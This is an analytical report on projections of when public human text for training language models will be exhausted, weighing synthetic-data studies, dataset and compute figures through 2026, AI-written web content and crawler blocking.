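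Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, came closest to measuring the rate. They tried to train the best 300-million-parameter model they could from 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. The baseline, which used the best number of passes and the strong weight decay from the group's 2025 work, reached a loss of 3.55 on held-out web text. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then rewrote each document as an encyclopedia article up to 32 times.

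The best mix of original and rewritten text lowered the loss to 3.41. The team used a scaling law for human text to calculate that the baseline would have needed 1.48 times as many human tokens to match this. The gain had nearly levelled off at 32 rewrites per document. Joining a document and all its rewrites into one long text raised this multiplier to 1.64. The best method, which split each document at 32 points and inserted generated reasoning that led from one part to the next, raised it to 1.80. The gains from these last two methods showed less sign of levelling off, so 1.80 may not be the limit.

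These results can be used to estimate how many synthetic tokens replace one human token. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, so 32 rewrites of every document came to about 3.7 billion tokens. They had the effect of 96 million human tokens (0.48 × 200 million), so about 39 rewritten tokens replaced one human token. The inserted passages of reasoning averaged 424 tokens, and about 14 of their tokens replaced one human token. A forecaster who counted each synthetic token as one human token would overstate the contribution of synthetic data more than tenfold.

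The exchange rate also affects how much compute synthetic data requires. Epoch estimated that generating data would roughly double the compute needed, assuming that one synthetic token replaces one human token. If the 39-to-1 rate held instead for the 102 trillion distinct tokens in Epoch's central case, developers would generate about 1,900 trillion tokens to gain the equivalent of 49 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter model could generate them with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is little compute at that scale. But a single training pass over them with a 15-trillion-parameter model would take 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, six times the compute of a compute-optimal run on 300 trillion human tokens. Most of the added compute would go to training on the synthetic text, and developers would probably stop well short of the full gain.

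Yu and Xiong's multiplier of 3.4 to 5.2 is much higher, but it comes from test scores. They counted effective tokens as the amount of fresh human text needed to reach the same average accuracy on nine tests. The gain over repetition reached 8.6 times for a 400-million-parameter model with 15 percent of its compute-optimal text. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 58.6 percent when trained on rewritten text and 57.8 percent when trained on an equal number of fresh human tokens.

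Rewriting probably beat fresh text because many of the rewrites were in question-and-answer form, which resembles the tests. One of the nine tests, HellaSwag, is closer to ordinary text prediction because the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. For the 2-billion-parameter model, rewriting closed only 42 percent of the gap between repeated and fresh text on HellaSwag, compared with 124 percent on the average of all nine tests. The multiplier for general text should therefore be well below the published range.

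Much of Yu and Xiong's gain also depends on how they trained the generator. They rewarded it for rewrites that were well written, faithful to the source and useful to the model at its current stage of training. Without this reward training, the multiplier in their 400-million-parameter experiment fell from 5.2 to 2.1. The share of the generator's question-and-answer rewrites that were faithful to the source rose from 35 percent to 96 percent with the training.

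### When the generator has read more than the student

When rewrites are unfaithful, the generator can also add knowledge from its own training. Kim and colleagues used a Llama model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 75,000 times as many as the 300-million-parameter model it generated data for. After the exhaustion date, developers of the largest models would have no generator with such an advantage, because every available model would have learned from the same stock of human text. Experiments that use a generator trained on far more text may overstate the gain from synthetic data.

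Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed most of this advantage. They trained a generator, the same size as the final model, on 5 billion tokens of educational web text. To teach it to follow instructions, they added 7 million tokens of rewrites from a stronger model, too few to pass on much knowledge. They then trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on mixes of the original text and the generator's rewrites.

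Rewriting still helped at every size, with the best mix reaching a lower loss than the best model trained on human text alone. Models trained only on the human text began to overfit when there was enough compute for more than three passes. The best share of rewritten text grew with compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it rose from 13 percent with compute for three passes to 71 percent with compute for 24.

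By the paper's formula, the 71 percent mix corresponds to about 4.7 passes over the human text plus 58 billion tokens of rewrites. The best plan was to repeat the human text about as often as the studies of repetition recommend and use the rest of the compute for rewriting. A developer can use both methods, so a forecast should apply a multiplier for rephrasing on top of the one for repetition. Roberts and colleagues report their gains as lower loss, not as equivalent human tokens, so their experiment supports a multiplier above 1 but doesn't give its size.

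### Whether the gain survives in larger models

All of these experiments used models thousands of times smaller than the one that would exhaust the human text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* offers a formula for how the value of paraphrased text changes with scale:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β.

D is the amount of human text and D′ the amount of repeated or paraphrased text. η is the exchange rate, the value of a repeated or paraphrased token relative to a fresh one. It falls as developers add more such text, so the total gain approaches a ceiling of R\* times the human text, where

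R\* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ.

The fitted values of ρ and σ are both negative, so the ceiling is lower for larger models and for models with more text per parameter. The fit used models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and up to 16 paraphrases of each document. The table uses the published constants at 20 tokens per parameter to show the total value of the text, as a multiple of the human text, with unlimited repetition or unlimited paraphrasing.

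| Parameters | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 600 million | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 2.5 | 1.03 |

If the trend continues, paraphrasing will add almost nothing to the largest models. But the drop is steep, and the last row is for a model more than ten times the size of the largest one tested. The set-up may also have disadvantaged paraphrasing. Each model trained on the human text once alongside the paraphrases, so adding paraphrases reduced the share of ordinary web text in the training data. Kim and colleagues adjusted that share and also repeated the human text. For a model like theirs, with two thirds of a token per parameter, the formula gives paraphrasing a ceiling of over 300 times the human text. Their gains from plain rephrasing levelled off at 32 rewrites, so the formula evidently does not hold under all conditions.

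Roberts and colleagues dispute the conclusion about large models. In a separate experiment, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model on data that was 32 percent rewritten text. Its average loss over 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model trained only on human text with the same budget. On 10 of the 16, it also did better than the model that generated the rewrites, which had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained with about ten times as much compute. So the generator's performance does not set a firm limit on what a model can learn from its rewrites.

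But the 22-billion-parameter model in this experiment had all the human text it could use, so the result doesn't show that rewriting can make up for a shortage. The gains were also uneven. Programming languages accounted for a third of the average improvement, and social media and forum posts for much of the rest. On C4, a standard sample of English web pages, the loss was 0.828 with rewrites and 0.827 without. The rewrites seem to have supplied kinds of text that were rare in the educational web pages, and a developer with the whole web would already have those.

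Nobody has yet tested whether rewriting helps a model with more than 7 billion parameters when there is too little human text to train it. The partial evidence suggests that larger models gain less. Kang and colleagues found that larger models did worse with a high share of synthetic text, and that models trained only on rewritten pages would fall behind those trained on ordinary pages as size increased. However, Tramel says that in mixture-of-experts models, which most leading developers now use, repetition starts to do more harm after about two passes. If developers can repeat text less often, rewriting has more room to help.

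The gain may also vary widely around the average, depending on the document. Tramel describes a 2025 experiment in which a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on the same material in varied forms, such as timelines and concept maps. It recalled rare facts as well as Llama 3.1-405B did. This fits a suggestion in the discussion of Nesov's post that rewriting helps most with rare subjects. A developer who rewrote only pages on rare subjects might get most of the benefit with far fewer synthetic tokens.

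### Text written from scratch

Microsoft's Phi models were the first serious attempt to train on text that a model had written without a source document. According to Tramel, the first Phi model used about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks in 2023, and Phi-4 used about 400 billion synthetic tokens in 2024, or 40 percent of its training text. Adding 400 billion tokens to Epoch's 102 trillion distinct tokens would increase the total by only 0.4 percent. It is hard to produce much more of this text because somebody has to think of new subjects for the model to write about, whereas rephrased text already has subjects from the web.

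Kang and colleagues give the best measure of how much human text can be replaced by synthetic text. They prompted a 7-billion-parameter model with keywords from Common Crawl to write textbook chapters. Models trained only on the chapters did notably worse than models trained on web pages. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on one third chapters and two thirds web pages did better than one trained only on web pages once the dataset passed about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two thirds chapters did worse.

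This result does translate into a multiplier, because the chapters used almost no human text as source material. A developer could replace a third of the web text without loss, so a given amount of web text would go 1.5 times as far. But the web text was again unfiltered, and a chapter would replace less of the higher-quality text in Epoch's effective stock. The advantage also shrank in larger models. A forecaster should treat 1.5 as the top of the range and 1 (no gain) as the bottom.

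Some of the benefit of synthetic textbooks may come from their density rather than from new knowledge. When DatologyAI had a model summarize web pages, Tramel reports, the summaries led to an average test score of 46.7 percent, compared with 47.1 percent for Cosmopedia, a large collection of synthetic textbooks and stories. If summaries do almost as well, a developer who already rephrases the web has little more to gain from textbooks, and a forecaster shouldn't just multiply the factors for rephrasing and textbooks.

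### Solutions that a program can check

Developers already produce checkable code on a large scale. In 2025, NVIDIA released 340 billion tokens of synthetic code, including programs translated from one programming language to another. Tramel also describes an 8-billion-parameter model that got a fifth of its trillion training tokens from reasoning data. It scored 49.9 percent on coding, compared with 40.9 percent for a model trained without the reasoning data. Scores like this show that the data improves particular skills, but no published experiment has measured how much general text checked solutions can replace.

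*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of synthetic mathematical data in fine-tuning, the further training a model gets after its main training. This is a narrower subject than the title suggests. The team started with about 520,000 mathematical web documents. One model wrote questions based on them and another wrote answers, producing 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. The team then fine-tuned existing Llama models on this data. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 71.3 percent on MATH, a test of competition problems.

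Qin and colleagues fitted a curve and concluded that gains diminish after about 300 billion synthetic tokens, which is 67 times as much data as they tried. The extrapolation probably goes too far, because on the same curves the 3-billion-parameter model has overtaken the 8-billion-parameter one at a trillion tokens, with 83.1 percent against 82.6. They did not check the answers before training on them, so their results can't show how much checking would help.

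A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful to a forecaster. It used only 2,000 documents and generated up to 150 questions from each. Rewording questions already in the documents soon stopped helping, but extracting concepts and combining them into new questions still improved results at 150 questions per document. This suggests that generating new mathematics questions can extend the same source text further than rephrasing can, at least for one well-defined skill.

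He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which models attempt tasks with software tools and learn from automatic checks. They separately varied the numbers of environments (the tools and settings in which a model works), tasks, and attempts per task. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, doubling the number of environments reduced the part of the loss that depended on environments by 25 percent. Doubling the number of tasks reduced the corresponding part by 16 percent, and doubling the attempts per task reduced its part by 7 percent.

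Attempts are easier to produce in bulk than new tasks or environments, since a developer can run the model again. So the number of checked tokens can grow with compute while their value for training grows much more slowly. To keep the model learning at the same pace, the developer needs new tasks and environments.

He and colleagues also found that performance started to collapse at 9.4 synthetic environments for each real one, 3.4 synthetic tasks for each real task and 1.4 synthetic attempts for each real attempt. Even if every synthetic item were as good as a real one, these limits would multiply the supply of environments by at most 10.4, tasks by 4.4 and attempts by 2.4. The multipliers apply to reinforcement learning, and a forecaster cannot transfer them to the stock of text. But they are evidence against an unlimited supply, even where automatic checks are available.

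The effect of a generator's additional training data is also strongest in mathematics and code. In the experiment with plentiful human text, Roberts and colleagues found that training only on rewrites lowered the loss from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte in mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 in code. Their generator had trained on specialized collections of mathematics and code that were missing from the experiment's human text. The rewrites therefore included information from other human writing, which Epoch's estimate of the stock of public text may already include.

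### A range for the synthetic multiplier

The table lists the results relevant to the effective stock. The last column gives a multiplier for a forecaster to apply after allowing for repetition.

| Study | Measure | Reported result | Usable multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Loss, fixed human text | 1.48–1.80 times as much text | 1.5–1.8 |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | Loss, fixed human text | Paraphrasing worth less than repetition from about 190 million parameters | About 1 |
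| Roberts and colleagues | Loss, fixed human text | Lower loss at every model size | Above 1, size unknown |
| Yu and Xiong | Test scores, fixed human text | 3.4–5.2 times repetition, 8.6 in one setting | 2–5, as an optimistic case |
| Kang and colleagues, rephrased text | Training speed | 5–10 times faster | None |
| *BeyondWeb* | Training speed | 2.7–7.7 times faster | None |
| Kang and colleagues, textbooks | Loss, compared with unfiltered web text | Replaced a third of the text | 1–1.5 |

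A reasonable central estimate for the multiplier is 1.5, with a range of 1 to 2. The bottom of the range reflects that rephrasing could stop helping in very large models. The top allows for better methods or some extra benefit from textbooks. A multiplier of 5 is optimistic because it would require the gains on tests to carry over to general text and persist in models thousands of times larger. The range is a judgment based on a handful of small experiments, not a statistical interval.

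With a multiplier of 1.5, Epoch's central stock of 306 trillion effective tokens becomes about 460 trillion, which delays the exhaustion date by roughly half a year. Multipliers from 1 to 2 give 306 to 612 trillion tokens, and even the optimistic end of that range delays the date by less than two years. These figures exclude checked solutions, which a fixed multiplier could not represent if their useful supply kept growing.

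Another problem with a multiplier is that it assumes synthetic text lowers the loss along the same curve as more human text would. In the fits by both Kang and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues, the mix of training text also changes E, the constant term in the loss formula. A better mix can lower E because it resembles the test material more closely, even if it contains no new information.

If synthetic text lowered E, the loss that remains even with unlimited model size and data, by 0.005, a developer with 1.4 trillion tokens of human text would need 1.2 times as much to get the same improvement, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla formula. A developer with 300 trillion tokens would need 5.7 times as much, because extra text lowers the loss so slowly at that scale. If E fell by more than 0.0106, no amount of extra human text would give the second developer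 the same improvement. A small experiment could therefore underestimate how much human text synthetic data can replace for large models if synthetic text lowers E, or overestimate it if the value of synthetic text declines with model size.

### What a usable scaling law would have to measure

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* has the right kind of formula, with an exchange rate that depends on model size, text per parameter and the amount of synthetic text. But it treats repetition and paraphrasing as alternatives. A forecaster needs to know their combined value, since the best plan in Roberts and colleagues' experiment used both. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the number of passes and the number of rewrites together, adjusting the mix for each combination. They should start with text that has already passed a good filter, so that gains from cleaning aren't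 counted as gains from synthesis.

The loss should be measured on a broad sample of human writing that includes rare subjects. Test scores are a useful second measure, but a law based on them may mostly describe how well the rewrites imitate the tests. The experiment should also include runs with several amounts of human text, to separate a change in E from a change in the value of each token. With only one amount, a lower E and a larger effective dataset can look the same.

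The most urgent gap in the evidence is the effect of model size. Researchers could fit the law on models of up to about 3 billion parameters, then test its predictions at 10 billion and 30 billion while keeping human text scarce. If the multiplier held steady, forecasters could use figures close to Kim and colleagues'. If it fell as fast as the formula for paraphrasing predicts, they could leave rephrasing out. The models should include mixture-of-experts designs, and the compute budget should cover training the generator, which Roberts and colleagues left out.

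The generator should learn only from the same human text as the final model. To simulate training after the exhaustion date, researchers would then have to repeat the process, with each new model generating text for the next while the original human text stays in the training data. Most experiments so far cover a single step from generator to student, but a forecaster needs to know whether later steps add as much as the first.

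For the law to cover checked solutions, forecasters would have to count distinct problems separately from attempts and measure how much training on them improves the prediction of ordinary text. A million correct proofs might greatly improve a model's mathematics but add almost nothing to its knowledge of history. In that case, no single figure could describe how much human text the proofs replace, and forecasters would need to estimate separate stocks of data and run-out dates for different abilities.

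## The projections compared with training runs up to late 2026

By Epoch's 2022 measure, developers ran out of high-quality text when projected, and training runs kept growing. Datasets reported up to 2025 closely followed the 2024 projection, but it is harder to test because the companies with the most capable models don't disclose the size of their datasets. Compute estimates exist for some of those models, but they have become a less reliable guide to how much text a developer uses.

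### The outcome of the 2022 date

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 11 trillion tokens and gave median dates of early and mid-2024 for its exhaustion. Databricks released DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens, in March 2024, and Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion, three weeks later. The compute-based version of the projection was equally accurate. It implied a training run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2024, and Epoch AI lists Llama 3.1-405B, released that July, at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

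Developers then went well past the supposed limit. By April 2025, Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, more than the top of the 2022 interval (17 trillion words, or about 21 trillion tokens). Compute also grew faster than forecast. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, which is at the bottom of the range the 2022 paper projected for 2030.

The projected date was right, but reaching it did not have the consequence most readers expected, because the limit of 11 trillion tokens applied only to developers who kept their 2022 mix of sources. Better filtering of web pages let developers abandon that mix.

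The 2024 projection's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens also depends on current practice, because it assumes how strictly developers filter text and how many times they train on it. A developer could exceed it by loosening the filter, just as Meta exceeded the 2022 figure by using more of the web, but there is less room to do this again. In 2022, the web held dozens of times more text than the high-quality stock. The 2024 estimate already includes the whole indexed web, so removing the filter entirely would increase the stock at most fivefold in the central case, and most of the added text would be poor. Any larger increase would have to come from private text, other media or synthetic data.

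### Dataset sizes since 2024

The 2024 projection starts at 10 trillion tokens at the beginning of 2024 and grows about 2.4-fold a year. The table compares this projection with the dataset sizes, in trillions of tokens, that Epoch AI has recorded for large models.

| Model | Date | Dataset size | Projected path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 16 | 16 |
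| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 24 |
| Llama 4 (all versions) | April 2025 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 38 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 40 |

The projection describes the largest dataset at each date, so smaller datasets do not contradict it. From Llama 3 to Qwen3, the largest dataset grew 2.4-fold in just over a year, almost exactly as projected. The two large models from the summer of 2025 used much less text than Qwen3, but a few months without a new record is too short a time to show that growth had slowed.

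Epoch AI's own figure for the growth of language datasets is higher, at 3.7-fold a year. If datasets had grown that fast from 10 trillion tokens, the largest would have reached about 56 trillion by April 2025 and 300 trillion by August 2026. Llama 3-70B was on that path in April 2024, but all the later models in the table fall short of it. The higher rate covers a longer period, and a change of units may inflate it slightly. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, gives the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. Epoch AI lists Falcon-180B at 2.6 trillion, although the model's developers reported 3.5 trillion tokens. It lists Llama 3 at the full 15 trillion tokens. Switching from words to tokens makes datasets look about a third larger without any new text.

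Epoch AI's data lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens, four times the size of Qwen3's dataset. A dataset of human text that large would completely change the comparison, but the figure may have been inferred from compute. It is close to what C = 6ND gives for a model with about 5 billion active parameters and the listed compute of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it was inferred this way, it would include repeats and possibly text that the model generated during later training, so it would be weak evidence about the stock of distinct text.

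Token counts are also hard to compare when a dataset includes pictures or video, as Llama 4's does. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about computing demand, gives the extreme example of Cosmos, Nvidia's family of models that simulate physical scenes. Nvidia trained Cosmos on 20 million hours of video, which it counted as 9 quadrillion tokens, or 125,000 per second. At the 30 tokens per second that Villalobos and colleagues used, the same video would come to about 2 trillion tokens.

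Epoch AI's data does not show how much of each dataset is synthetic. NVIDIA reported that 30 percent of the tokens in Nemotron-CC were synthetic. If Qwen3's dataset had the same share, about 25 trillion of its 36 trillion tokens would come from the stock of human text, and the record for human text would be about three months behind the projected path instead of slightly ahead of it.

The projection also implies a turning point before its 2028 date. In the central case, only about 102 trillion tokens of the effective stock are distinct, and the projected path reaches that number in about August 2026. From then on, a developer staying on the path would need to repeat text, loosen the filter, or use material other than public human text. If frontier developers have kept to the trend, they have recently started to face this choice.

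### The compute behind GPT-6 Astra

The best public figures for the largest models of 2026 are for compute. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In October, Aatish Bhatia of the New York Times published a graphic that used Epoch AI's estimates to put its training at nearly 10²⁷ operations. According to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), this is more than 50 million times the compute used to train GPT-1 in 2018.

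When a developer does not publish its training compute, Epoch AI can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved in practice, as Info Data explains. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, the business reporter 吕 (2026) quotes an OpenAI vice president as saying that the company used more than 100,000 chips in Texas to pre-train Astra. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would perform 10²⁷ operations in ten million seconds, or just under four months, so the estimate is plausible for a training run of that size.

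A compute-optimal run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens. The projected dataset size at the time of Astra's release was 103 trillion tokens, so if Astra's training was compute-optimal, it used little more than half the projected amount and left most of the human text unused.

Compute has grown more slowly than the 2024 forecast implied, at least in the runs with public estimates. Fourfold annual growth from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 would have given 2.2 × 10²⁷ by September 2026. Astra used less than half of that. Compute grew about threefold a year from Gemini Ultra to Astra, compared with the roughly fivefold a year that Epoch AI finds for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Another company may have trained a larger model without releasing enough information to estimate its compute, which would narrow the gap.

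The 2024 projection put the crossing at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, fifty times Astra's compute. The next table shows how long training compute would take to grow that much from September 2026.

| Growth in compute | Time to grow fiftyfold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.6 years | Early 2030 |
| Fourfold a year | 2.8 years | Mid-2029 |
| Fivefold a year | 2.4 years | Early 2029 |
| Sixfold a year | 2.2 years | Late 2028 |

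Based on compute alone, the crossing looks likely to come a year or two after the median date of 2028, which is still within the published range. This assumes compute-optimal training. A run that used 400 tokens per active parameter, as DeepSeek-V3 did, would need only 1.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP to process 300 trillion tokens, and Astra is already close to that.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens the link to text

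The formula C = 6ND connects compute to text because, in pre-training, every token the model processes comes from the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts at problems. Generating and training on each token of an attempt takes about 8N operations, a third more than training on a token of pre-training text, but the problem may be the only human writing involved.

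Suppose a problem is 200 tokens long and the model makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. Generating these 10 million tokens and training on them uses as much compute as pre-training on 13 million tokens of web text. An estimate based on counting chips includes all of this compute, so converting the total into text with the Chinchilla rule will overstate the demand for human writing.

The size of the error depends on the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning. Because the amount of text needed grows with the square root of pre-training compute, it falls by a smaller proportion than that compute does. If half of Astra's compute went to reinforcement learning, compute-optimal pre-training would need 41 trillion tokens instead of 58 trillion. If nine tenths did, it would need 18 trillion, not much more than Llama 3 used in 2024.

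A rise in the share of compute used for reinforcement learning also slows the growth of demand for text. If total compute quadrupled each year while that share rose from 10 to 80 percent over two years, total compute would grow sixteenfold but compute for pre-training would grow only 3.6-fold. Compute-optimal datasets would then grow by about 37 percent a year instead of doubling. The slowdown would last only as long as the share kept rising, but two years of it would delay the exhaustion date by about a year.

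OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the result of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Pre-training used more than 100,000 chips, which suggests that it still took a lot of compute. But the number of chips does not show how long each phase lasted, so it cannot be used to work out how the total compute was divided.

### How much of the web AI now writes

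The forecast's stock of text has also become harder to measure, because it is supposed to contain only human writing. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published by the American polling organization Pew in August 2026, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues sampled nearly half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl's collections between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a program that detects AI writing.

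In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, a detector found significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited 10 percent of them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was more than a third. The detector makes mistakes in both directions, but the older pages give an idea of how often it wrongly flags human writing. It flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. In the first half of 2026, it flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages.

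The one-third figure is less certain than the 10 percent figure. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random selection. Other studies suggest a similar or higher share. Pew cites research by Dolezal and colleagues that used the Internet Archive and found AI writing on 35 percent of new websites. Parekh cites work by the company Graphite, which found that the AI-written share of new English-language web articles passed half in late 2024 and then levelled off. Articles are only one kind of web page, which may explain part of the difference.

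These numbers have little direct effect on the projected date. Removing 10 percent of the stock brings exhaustion forward by about six weeks at the 2024 growth rate. If AI writes a third of new text, a web that appears to grow by 5 percent a year gains only a little over 3 percent in human text, which brings the date forward by roughly another month.

Filtering could raise the share of AI-written text in training data, because developers' filters favor clean, well-organized prose, which language models produce easily. If AI-written pages passed a filter twice as often as human ones, a web that was 10 percent AI-written would yield a dataset that was about 18 percent AI-written, assuming pages of equal length. A developer that had generated none of this text itself might report the whole dataset as web text. A forecaster who counted it all as human text would then overstate both the human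 text available and the human text used.

Human and AI writing also can't be cleanly separated. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that AI had substantially edited as well as pages it had written. If a local reporter attends a council meeting, drafts an article and has a chatbot rewrite it, the wording comes from the chatbot but the information comes from the reporter. It would make sense to exclude that page from a forecast of the stock of human prose, but a forecast of how much new information developers can still collect should include it.

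### Sites that shut out crawlers

The forecast also assumes that text is public. Public text used to be about as available to developers as to readers, but website owners can treat the two differently. A file called robots.txt lists which pages automated programs, known as crawlers, may visit, and it can set separate rules for individual crawlers. A newspaper can therefore allow Google's search crawler and disallow those that collect training data. Owners can also forbid the use of their text for training in their terms of service, put pages behind a login or use technical measures to block crawlers.

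An estimate based on Google's index misses this kind of closure, because a page stays in the index even when a developer loses permission to collect it. The effect on the projected date depends on how much of the usable text the closed sites hold. If they held a quarter, the date would move about four months earlier, and if they held half, almost ten months. The best-edited sites have the most to sell and so the strongest reason to close, so closures would reduce the quality of the available text more than the number of tokens.

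However, developers still have the copies of the text that they made earlier. A company that collected most of the web in 2022 can keep training on that copy, subject to legal challenges, while a newcomer has to start from what remains open. Developers can also pay for access. Each developer would therefore have its own stock and exhaust it at a different time, which a single date for the whole industry does not show.

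Closures also affect measurements of AI writing. Pew's pages came from Common Crawl, whose crawler some sites block. On a web of 90 human-written pages and 10 AI-written ones, blocking the crawler from only 30 of the human-written pages would raise the AI-written share of the remaining pages from 10 to 14 percent, even if nobody published anything new. Some of the rise in AI writing in a crawl could therefore come from sites with human writing blocking the crawler. The higher share is still the correct one for a developer who relies on the same crawl.

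### What undisclosed datasets conceal

The 2024 web summary by Villalobos and colleagues still gives 2026 to 2032 as the range for when the stock of human text will be fully used. In the October issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) lists new research on AI agents, prices, Chinese companies and benchmarks, but no new estimate of the stock. Two weeks later, Parekh was still quoting the 2024 range. Epoch therefore appears to have left its forecast unchanged, even though the first year of the range is almost over.

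Nobody outside the leading companies can say whether one of them has already reached the crossing. OpenAI has not published the size of Astra's dataset, and a model could be trained on very different amounts of text with the same compute. The table shows how many trillions of tokens a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would process in pre-training, counting repeats.

| Share of compute spent on pre-training | 20 tokens per active parameter | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
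|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58 | 129 | 258 |
| 50% | 41 | 91 | 183 |
| 10% | 18 | 41 | 82 |

The highest figure is 14 times the lowest, a gap equal to three years of growth on the projected path. At 18 trillion tokens, Astra would have used about as much text as Qwen2.5 did in 2024, which would suggest that the exhaustion date is still years away. At 258 trillion, it would have come close to using the full effective stock, probably with more than two passes over the distinct text. That would put the exhaustion date at the early end of Epoch's range.

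Outsiders could not test the forecast properly from the total number of training tokens alone. A developer could reach 200 trillion tokens by training twice on 100 trillion human tokens, or by training once on 50 trillion human tokens and 150 trillion synthetic ones. The first approach would use nearly all the distinct human text in the central estimate, and the second about half. Outsiders would also need to know the number of distinct human tokens, the number of passes over them, and how much of the text came from private or licensed sources, which Epoch's stock excludes.

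Published datasets can't fill this gap, because the developers who publish them may not be typical. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are about a third of the distinct usable text in the central case, so developers of the best-documented models still had plenty of text left in 2025. To reach 300 trillion tokens by the end of 2026, the largest dataset would have had to grow about 3.6-fold a year from Qwen3's size. That is faster than the 2.4-fold growth in the 2024 projection but slightly slower than Epoch AI's reported trend of 3.7-fold. A dataset of that size in 2026 therefore remains possible, though there is no public evidence of one.
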